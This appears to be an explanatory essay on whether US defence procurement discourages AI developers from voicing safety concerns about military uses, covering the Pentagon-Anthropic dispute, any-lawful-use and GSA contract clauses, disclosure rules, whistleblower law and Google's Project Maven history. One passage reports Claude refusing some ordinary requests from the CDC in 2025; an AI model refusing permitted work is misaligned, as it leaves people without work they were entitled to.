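# Does defence procurement deter AI companies from voicing safety concerns about military uses?

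## The question and what would count as an answer

Defence ministries now buy from the companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same model can draft a bank's letters, summarise intelligence reports or propose targets. Some of the companies have said that certain military uses are unsafe. Deterrence, also known as a chilling effect, occurs when a company says less about such dangers than it otherwise would because it fears the consequences. Finding out whether defence buying has this effect requires knowing companies' motives and which concerns they left unvoiced, and outsiders can see little of either. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) fell out with one of its AI suppliers in early 2026.

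### How a defence ministry buys a general-purpose model

A defence ministry can start with a pilot. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to the American developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that such agreements sit outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most US government contracts, so the two sides set the terms by negotiation.

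The $200 million figure is a maximum. OpenAI's award was announced a month before the others, and the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, still lists the agreement's potential value at $1,999,999, with the end date extended by a year to June 2027. Even the full $200 million would equal only 2 percent of the annual revenue that OpenAI claimed in 2025. The pilot money alone is therefore unlikely to explain any fear these companies have of the Pentagon.

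Models also reach the military through other companies. An agency may buy AI through a cloud provider or as an added feature of office software it already licenses. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion under which Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon run the Pentagon's cloud computing. A prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract, may also build another company's model into its own product. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the data company Palantir. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the developer's rights may then depend on its commercial agreement with the contractor, and that its leverage differs from that of a company that deals with the Pentagon directly.

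Companies face further hurdles when they work on classified networks. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, and the company cannot read what military users type into its models once they are running on those networks, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to classified use of products from eight companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic.

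A usage restriction is a contract term or published policy by which a supplier forbids certain uses of its AI. Tillipman notes that the vendor's standard conditions are the starting point when the government buys commercial software on commercial terms, and that contractors routinely restrict government use of their products. In June 2025 an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies prohibited use of its models for developing or using weapons. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called that policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts include an any-lawful-use clause, which lets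 the government use a system for every purpose the law allows and so rules out such restrictions.

### Speaking and refusing

A company that thinks a military use is unsafe can tell the buyer in private, and the July 2025 agreements provide an occasion to do so. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that all four companies agreed to give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategies and to hold "risk forecasting" exercises about the dangers of future models. The article is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that a public records lawsuit produced.

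A company can also put a safety concern into a published policy, as OpenAI did with weapons, or refuse a contract term. It can make a public statement, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did in a January 2026 essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its staff may also speak, sometimes against their own management. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings.

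A warning gives the buyer information and leaves it free to go ahead, whereas a refusal withholds something the buyer wants. Accounts of the 2026 dispute often conflate the two, although a company can do either without the other.

| | Accepts the buyer's term | Refuses the buyer's term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Speaks publicly** | OpenAI, February 2026: agreed to "all lawful purposes" and publicly named uses it considered off limits | Anthropic, February 2026: turned the same standard down and published its reasons |
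| **Stays silent in public** | A supplier that signs and mentions no danger, either because it sees none or because it keeps its worries to itself | A company that turns a term down, or never bids, and tells no outsider |

The table classifies how a company responds to one contract term, so the same company can be in different cells for different terms. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported on contract text in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines an instruction. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the text was an early draft, and that the company had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. By that account, OpenAI belongs in the bottom right cell for this term, though it signed the rest of the agreement.

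Outsiders learned of the episode about seven months later, and only because journalists had sued. A government lawyer confirmed to the journalists that the document was the signed contract, then told them hours later to disregard the confirmation.

The whole bottom row has roughly this difficulty. In the released contracts, the government blacked out its descriptions of later work, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has not publicly outlined everything it does with these models. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell what there was to object to. One of the few glimpses comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute in court. She said that at a meeting in February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that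 the Pentagon had many other vendors who "have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. If Hegseth was right, the other suppliers had been quiet in private too. But he was pressing Anthropic to sign, which gave him a reason to say so, and his remark does not explain why the others had kept quiet.

### Two sources of pressure

A government buyer can withhold business from a supplier, by awarding a contract to someone else or letting one lapse, and it can also impose penalties. The heaviest penalty so far is the supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. This designation lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier from contracts and subcontracts. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to drop its last two usage restrictions. A designation can cost an AI company far more than the lost contract, because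 many defence contractors are also customers of AI companies.

Pressure also comes from critics, customers and staff, who can react badly to any mention of military work. About 600 Google employees signed a petition in April 2026 asking the company to stay out of classified military work. Users uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. A company that expects such reactions may say as little as possible about its military customers, and so not mention the dangers either.

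However, the second pressure, public criticism, can also lead a company to say more. OpenAI published new contract language on domestic surveillance within days of announcing its deal, while facing a boycott and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Tillipman attributes the change to the backlash, not to any formal legal review.

Whether the government's pressure deters companies from speaking depends largely on whether it penalises public criticism or the refusal of a contract term. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic was a supply chain risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Government lawyers had made a similar argument in court, saying the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had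 refused the term without commenting publicly. Lin rejected this and found that the company's public criticism had been a substantial motive, though a federal appeals court in Washington later upheld a second designation made under a different law. If Michael is right, the threat discourages refusal, and a supplier can criticise as much as it likes provided it signs. On Lin's reading, the government punished the company for its speech, which gives other suppliers reason to watch what they say.

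### What would show deterrence

The clearest sign of deterrence would be a company changing what it says after a threat. Suppose a developer has warned for years that its models are too unreliable to select targets, a rival is punished for saying the same, and the warning disappears from the developer's next policy. A researcher would still have to rule out that the models had improved or that management had changed its mind. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google reversed a similar ban in 2025. Both changes came before the Pentagon had threatened any AI developer with a designation, so fear of one cannot explain them.

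Internal documents would be stronger evidence because they can show, in a company's own words, why it stayed silent. For example, an executive might cut a paragraph from a report and note that the Pentagon would take it badly. Such documents sometimes emerge in litigation. The California case put months of emails between Amodei and Michael on the record, but Amodei's company did voice its concerns, and the suppliers that kept quiet were not parties to the case.

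Testimony is easier to find, but what it shows depends on who fears whom. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that "people are scared of retaliation", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google answered that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Liguori was describing employees' fear of their employer, which bears on whether staff can speak when the company does not, but is not evidence that Google is afraid of the Pentagon.

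One could also compare suppliers with companies that build similar models but do not sell to the military. If the non-suppliers talk more freely about the same dangers, that would be evidence for deterrence. But companies choose whether to enter the market, and those with the strongest objections may never have bid. The comparison group is also small, since four of the leading American developers took the July 2025 awards.

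This list excludes predictions, though people often cite them as if they belonged on it. In Northeastern Global News' *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*, Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management, warned that companies "may hesitate to develop safety or ethical guardrails". R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* similarly warns that the rest of the industry would now regard safety constraints as negotiable under enough pressure. Both appeared within about a week of Hegseth's announcement, before anyone could have observed an effect. Both also concern guardrails and contract limits, the columns of the table, rather than what companies will say.

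A court's finding of a chilling effect does not settle whether companies are actually deterred, because the legal test concerns a hypothetical speaker. In US constitutional law, retaliation is a government penalty imposed because of protected speech, and part of the test is whether the penalty would "chill a person of ordinary firmness". Anthropic met that standard, and the government did not contest the point, even though the company had responded to the designation with two lawsuits.

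### Other reasons for saying nothing

A company may be silent because it agrees with the buyer. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) includes a survey in which 64.54 percent of the sample said they trust the Pentagon to use AI ethically and 1.82 percent said they do not. When deciding whether to work with the Pentagon, firms appeared to worry less about ethics than about the difficulty and cost of performing a contract. The study predates Hegseth's any-lawful-use order and the Anthropic dispute, and firms hoping for military business have some reason to overstate their trust. Still, so few expressed distrust that it would be rash to assume every quiet supplier is afraid to speak.

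Commercial interest is harder to separate from deterrence, since losing a sale also costs the company money. It probably helps to ask whether the company is reacting to something the buyer might do to it, or would be just as discreet about any large customer. Competition complicates this distinction because it can discourage objections without any threat from the buyer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in March 2026 that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". A company that believes this may conclude that objecting would lose it the work without changing how the military uses AI.

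Secrecy can also prevent companies from voicing concerns. The July 2025 agreements allow them to receive briefings on military missions and threats, some of them classified, and a person who reveals classified information can go to prison. An engineer who learns in such a briefing that a model performs badly at some task may have no lawful way to say so in public, even if the employer is willing to speak out. Secrecy can also keep a company from learning about a military use of its tools, and so from warning about it. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

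Finally, some executives hold that these decisions belong to elected governments. "You do not get to make operational decisions," Altman told OpenAI's staff at the same meeting. That is a good reason for a company to accept the government's terms, but a weaker reason to keep quiet, because a supplier can leave the decision to the government and still report that its product is unreliable. In the February 2026 statement explaining its refusal, Anthropic accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and also said that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do.

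## The contract clauses that limit what a supplier can restrict or say

In the AI strategy sent to the department's senior leaders on 9 January, Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). His stated aim was for the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

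A supplier that signs such a clause can still tell the contracting officer, who signs and administers the contract for the government, that its model is not reliable enough for the job. The memorandum contains no instruction to keep such opinions private, but other passages suggest that officials would not welcome a warning. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which a model does what people intend. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers", and he made fielding the newest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases. A developer that wanted two more months to test a model on targeting data could therefore do worse in the next competition than a rival that delivered its model immediately.

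### Why the government rejects suppliers' limits

At the February meeting with Anthropic, Hegseth also said that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" it, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This position reflects an argument about who is accountable for military decisions. Congress and the courts can hold the Pentagon to the law and voters can remove a government, but suppliers are not elected. There is also a practical argument. If one targeting system runs several companies' models, each with its own list of forbidden uses, officers have to check several policies that the companies' lawyers may revise next quarter. Officers don't have to do this for suppliers that accept the law as the only limit.

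Much then depends on what the law forbids. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But it is a departmental policy, and the deputy secretary can waive its review process for an urgent military need (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The Pentagon can also rewrite it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June. A supplier that signed in the spring because the directive reassured it has no say in the new version. On surveillance, Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". These weaknesses in the directive and in surveillance law are reasons for suppliers to set their own limits, or for Congress to tighten the law, but they don't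 resolve the complaint that officers have to deal with several vendors' policies.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs shared purchasing for the federal government, and the Pentagon can buy through its contracts. In March 2026 it released a draft clause that went further than Hegseth's order. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would have overridden any conflicting supplier policies. It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier would not have had to retrain the model.

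The ban on refusals applies to the software itself as well as to the supplier's written terms. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Under the March draft, such refusals could have breached the contract. The law firm Baker Botts read the draft as overriding vendors' safety policies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" about the changes, starting with the licence, in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026).

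GSA conceded a narrower licence in its June revision, which limited the government's use of a model to the purposes and scope of work in the contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Under that wording, a supplier that had sold a tool for summarising documents could argue that the licence did not cover choosing targets. That argument would fail if the contract described the purpose broadly. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the change (PSC, 2026).

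Another association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, was less satisfied. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that the June text would still "take precedence over conflicting provisions in the Contractor's policies". The comments also warn of a "chilling effect", but on contractors' use of AI rather than their speech, because the clause holds resellers responsible for models that other companies control.

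GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies only where the model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into or comes out of the model. The clause still overrides the supplier's commercial agreements. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it came into force on 19 October as a class deviation, which is an agency's departure from the standard regulations for a whole category of contracts. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is to follow. In the meantime, contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts.

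Some of the final terms require a supplier to disclose information, but only to the government as its customer. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a supplier must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, and must report a material violation of the clause or an incident affecting government data within 72 hours. It must also give the government commercially reasonable means of human oversight and intervention. Separate rules cover a decline in a model's safety or performance, so a company that discovers its model has become less safe may have a contractual duty to tell the government.

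### What the defence authorisation act may change

Congress sets much of the Pentagon's policy through an annual defence authorisation act, and by early December 2026 it had not passed the act for fiscal 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version on 22 July, while the Senate's stalled after a failed procedural vote on 14 July. Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the final text could appear within days. Both bills expire if Congress does not enact a compromise before 3 January 2027.

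The Senate committee's text would require that human operators be able to supervise AI weapons and intervene, and would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee wanted Directive 3000.09 to cover target selection and mission planning too. Liang mentions Hegseth's order as a cause of the senators' unease but describes no provision to repeal it.

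The bills could still change what the order means in practice. If Congress requires human supervision of a weapon, unsupervised use becomes unlawful and the any-lawful-use clause no longer covers it. Such a statute would give a supplier worried about autonomous weapons some of the protection of a usage restriction, and it would bind the military whichever company supplied the model. It would help less with surveillance, where Liang finds the Senate text less specific than other Democratic proposals.

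However, a section listed in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) would amend the defence procurement rules to protect government data from unauthorised disclosure and keep companies from training commercial models on it. Depending on how the rule defined government data, it could make evidence of a model's failures harder to publish.

### Terms on releasing information

A clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's addition to the general procurement rules, already limits what contractors may make public. Contracting officers use the clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, when a contractor will handle or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive for the public. The contractor may not release to anyone outside its own organisation any unclassified information "pertaining to any part of this contract or any program related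 to this contract". The clause exempts information that is already public, research that the contracting officer has designated in writing as fundamental, and releases that the officer has approved in writing. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the release and identify the information, the medium and the purpose. Subcontractors must apply through the prime contractor.

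A company can still argue that language models are too unreliable to choose targets, because that is an opinion about a technology. But the clause does cover the evidence that would make the argument persuasive, such as a statement that "our model failed in the Army's trial last spring". It has no exception for safety and sets no deadline for the officer to reply. The buyer therefore decides whether the public hears about a fault in the product, and a company that expects a refusal may never ask for permission.

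Publicity clauses are a smaller obstacle. A standard GSA term forbids a contractor to mention its contract in advertising in a way that implies the government endorses or prefers its product, which public criticism of a military use is unlikely to do. Subcontracts often go further and require the prime contractor's consent to any public statement about the work. A developer whose model reaches the military inside another company's product may therefore need that company's permission to comment, and that company has its own reasons to avoid a dispute with the Pentagon.

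Data ownership terms can limit what a supplier says about a model's failures. Under GSA's final clause, the government owns its data, including what a model produces for it, and the supplier must protect that data from unauthorised disclosure. The best evidence that a model is failing, its wrong answers, therefore belongs to the government. The March draft would also have made the government's test data and methods government data, and required suppliers to treat customised models as the government's confidential information. Mondaq notes that the final version excludes metadata and logs from its definition of outputs, which may give a supplier a little more freedom to discuss patterns of use.

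Classified work also restricts what individuals can say. A standard security form attached to classified contracts bars public release of even unclassified information about the contract without government approval. Each person with access signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life unless the government releases them from it. People may receive classified information only if they hold a clearance and need the information for official work. The nondisclosure agreement expressly preserves the right to communicate with Congress and to report dangers to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog.

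The July 2025 awards are other transaction agreements, so the standard clauses bind those four developers only where the parties included them in the agreements, but the secrecy laws apply either way.

### Which disclosures the law protects

Three sets of rules protect people who disclose problems, but each leaves a gap where a use is lawful but unsafe. FAR 52.203-19, a clause in the general procurement rulebook, forbids contractors from requiring staff or subcontractors to sign confidentiality agreements that would stop them lawfully reporting "waste, fraud, or abuse". It protects only reports to a government investigator or law enforcement official authorised to receive them, so it doesn't cover telling a newspaper or another customer. It also doesn't affect the government's own secrecy agreements for classified work. If a model regularly mistakes farmers for soldiers but meets its specification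 and is fairly priced, the clause may not protect someone who reports the problem, because there may be no waste, fraud or abuse.

Under the whistleblower protections in 10 U.S.C. § 4701, a defence contractor may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is a violation of law related to a contract, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Such a danger does not have to involve a breach of the law, so a legal use can qualify. The statute protects disclosures to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, a court, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, but not disclosures to journalists.

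The word "specific" would probably rule out a general fear that language models make things up. It is uncertain whether civilians in a foreign war zone count as part of the public whose safety the law protects. Work for intelligence agencies falls under a separate statute. The law refers to contracts and grants, so it is doubtful whether it covers staff working under an other transaction agreement.

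California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most capable AI models from silencing or punishing staff responsible for assessing serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and if it involves particular kinds of harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

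SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it doesn't cover a legal military use that endangers civilians, however many people that use might kill. The same employee could still report that the developer had broken the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow, but only if that framework included commitments about military use.

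All of these rules limit an employer's power to punish or gag its staff, but none of them stops the Pentagon from taking its business away from a company that complains.

### The ordinary ways to drop a supplier

The government can use several ordinary powers under the Federal Acquisition Regulation to part with a supplier it finds difficult.

| Route | Notice to the supplier | Grounds the government needs |
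| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-renewal | None required: an officer gives notice to extend a contract, not to let it end | None |
| Termination for convenience | Written notice, which can take effect at once | The government's own interest |
| Termination for cause | Usually a written warning and at least ten days to correct the failure | A failure to perform or to comply with the contract |
| Suspension | Written notice when the exclusion takes effect, then 30 days to respond | Adequate evidence of misconduct, and an immediate need to act |
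| Debarment | Written notice of the proposal, then 30 days to respond; exclusion starts with the proposal | A conviction, a serious breach of contract or another cause of similar gravity |

Suspension and debarment bar a company from new contracts across the executive branch. Debarment usually lasts up to three years. Both are poorly suited to punishing a critic, because the regulation permits them only to protect the government, not to punish, and neither criticising the Pentagon nor declining a contract term resembles the listed causes. The two laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, Section 3252 of the defence procurement statutes and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), are separate from this system.

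The routes at the top of the table are more useful to an annoyed customer. After a termination for convenience, the supplier is paid for the work it has done and its reasonable costs of stopping. To overturn the decision, it has to show bad faith or an abuse of discretion, which few contractors manage. The US Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the Constitution protects existing contractors from termination in retaliation for their speech, but left open whether this protection extends to companies bidding for new work. The larger difficulty is proving retaliation, because an official who lets a contract run out need not record a reason. A company that had complained the month before would have little evidence beyond the timing.

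Even Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch from Claude if it wanted another supplier. Basumallik and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". Buyers have good reasons to avoid depending on one company, but the change should also make each supplier easier to replace.

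Declining to renew a supplier's contract without saying why is lawful in most cases and nearly impossible for outsiders to detect. A small firm that depends on defence work may keep all its complaints private to avoid losing contracts this way, though the large AI developers have less to lose.

### A model that misidentifies targets

Suppose a developer supplies a model, through a prime contractor, for a classified system that proposes targets. The contract contains an any-lawful-use clause. An engineer from the developer, working on site with a clearance, notices that the model repeatedly labels ambulances as military trucks in thermal images. (Without someone on site the developer might never find out.)

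The engineer can tell colleagues at the developer who hold the right clearance and need the information for their work. The chief executive of a cleared company will usually hold a clearance, but the researchers best able to diagnose the fault may not, so they might have to work from a description that omits the military details.

The developer can report a problem to the military. Because its contract is with the prime contractor, the report would normally go through that company to the programme office and the contracting officer. No secrecy rule prevents this if the developer uses approved channels. Self-interest is also a reason to report, because a company that knowingly helps to bill the government for a product that does not meet the contract's requirements risks liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

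A written warning may also have some legal force. The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and what counts as feasible depends partly on what they know. A commander who has read that the system confuses ambulances with trucks, and keeps acting on its proposals without further checks, is in a weaker legal position than one who never knew. The warning could therefore make a use unlawful, and so not covered by "any lawful use", even though the developer gave up its right to forbid anything. Military lawyers would decide whether that had happened, not the developer.

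If the programme office does nothing, the developer or the engineer can take the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general, or to members of Congress through secure channels. § 4701 should protect the engineer from reprisals by the employer if the work is under a covered contract and the danger counts as substantial and specific. Repeated confusion of ambulances with trucks looks specific enough. No equivalent statute protects the developer. If the prime contractor switches to another model at the end of the year, it can say that the other model was cheaper.

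Other customers are harder to warn. An allied army may be using the same model on the same kind of images, but the developer cannot pass on the classified finding without the US government's permission. It cannot tell a journalist either. The California attorney general has no clearance, and has little role because of the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The developer can try to reproduce the fault with unclassified images. If the result draws on nothing from the classified work or the contract, the developer can publish it as a general limitation of the model. A cautious lawyer would still want the contracting officer to see the text first, because "any program related to this contract" is a broad phrase. The public might eventually read a line in the model's documentation advising against its use for identifying vehicles in thermal images, but would have no way of knowing what prompted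 it.

Congress may create a more regular channel for such reports. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a House provision for a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, and the Senate committee's text would set up a repository that includes near misses. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would have the secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). A central record would at least make it harder for one programme office to keep the engineer's report to itself.

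## Google: from Project Maven to classified work

Google, rather than the Pentagon, was responsible for much of the early secrecy around the company's first big military AI contract. In September 2017 Google was starting work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. It worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, instead of contracting directly with the Pentagon, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had used this arrangement to conceal its role. The public found out in March 2018. Google's record since then is a useful test of whether public criticism makes a company quieter, because for most of that time the Pentagon was not threatening any AI developer.

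### Project Maven, 2017 and 2018

Leaked emails in which Google's managers discussed what to say about Maven give unusually direct evidence of their motives. Aileen Black, who led sales to the US government, told colleagues that a press release would need consent from both Google and the Pentagon. Black added that the Pentagon "will not say anything about Google without our approval", according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Black also worried that details would come out through the Freedom of Information Act, the US public records law, and wrote of "the need to keep Google under the radar", The Intercept (2019) reported.

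Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google's cloud business, was most worried about the word "AI" and wrote, "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," the New York Times reported in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (2018). Li called the subject "red meat to the media" and wanted to protect the image of "Humanistic AI" that the cloud business had been promoting. Black expected the news to leak anyway and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms, but Google never did.

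These managers were afraid of journalists. In the published messages, nobody worries that the Pentagon will punish Google for talking, and the Pentagon seems to have let Google decide whether to talk. But nobody warns that the software is unreliable or dangerous either. Google was hiding the contract and its use of AI, rather than a known fault. The emails are therefore strong evidence that fear of criticism can make a company conceal military work, but much weaker evidence that it makes a company conceal safety concerns. Concealing the work still affects whether safety concerns are raised, because Google's engineers could not object to a use of their technology that they hadn't heard of.

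Google also had revenue to protect. Its share of the deal was $15 million over 18 months, and Black expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. At a staff meeting after the news broke, Diane Greene, the head of the cloud business, described the contract as worth "only" $9 million.

By early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the company "should not be in the business of war", according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). About 4,000 eventually signed. They wanted Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, reported that about a dozen employees resigned, some over ethics and some over the lack of transparency. Google defended the project by saying that the software flagged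 images for a human to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

At the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons but promised that Google would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas", including cybersecurity and search and rescue (AFP, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2018). Fear of criticism had made Google secretive in 2017, but the criticism it then received led it to publish a list of military uses it considered unacceptable.

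It is not known whether Google had anything more specific to warn about. When The Intercept requested the Pentagon's records on Google's part in Maven, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them. In a December 2018 memo, a senior official argued that releasing information about Maven could help an enemy and endanger lives. The information that stayed secret included how often the software mistook one object for another.

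### The weapons pledge and its removal

Google dropped the pledge on 4 February 2025. The table compares the list on Google's old principles page with the wording that replaced it, taken from Google's *AI Principles* and The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

| | Principles of 2018 | Principles since February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Weapons** | No weapons, and no other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | No specific commitment |
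| **Surveillance** | No technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | No specific commitment |
| **International law and human rights** | No technology "whose purpose contravenes" their widely accepted principles | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep in line with those principles |
| **Benefits and risks** | Proceed where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides" | Proceed where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |

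The last row has hardly changed. Google already weighed benefits against risks in 2018, but it ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance whatever their benefits. The 2025 revision removed those exclusions.

This may be what Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, meant when he told staff that the principles "haven't changed". Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind in June 2026, recounts the remark in a memoir of the dispute, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Turner replies that deciding case by case doesn't count as having a principle, because a principle has to be a commitment made in advance so that nobody can argue their way out of it later. Turner's argument is stronger here, since outsiders could check Google's conduct against the exceptions but not against a private judgement about benefits.

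Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" (Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025). They wrote that democracies should lead, and that like-minded companies and governments should together build AI that "supports national security" (Common Dreams, 2025). They did not mention the old promises (AFP, in Fortune, 2025), so they did not say whether AI had become reliable enough for weapons or why Google had stopped objecting to them.

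AFP also noted that the revision came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but thin evidence of fear, since a company can also seek a new government's favour to win sales. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned it too, but this time Google did not give way.

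Google had used the old list to tell the public that it thought certain uses were wrong and to tell buyers not to ask for them. It withdrew both messages when it deleted the list, so it is hard to tell whether the company wanted to voice fewer objections or only to increase sales.

### The classified agreement of April 2026

Google was already a large Pentagon supplier when it negotiated over classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform built on Google's Gemini chatbot, for all its personnel in December 2025, and that Google supplied AI agents for unclassified use in March 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that managers had told DeepMind staff at a January meeting that more such agreements were coming.

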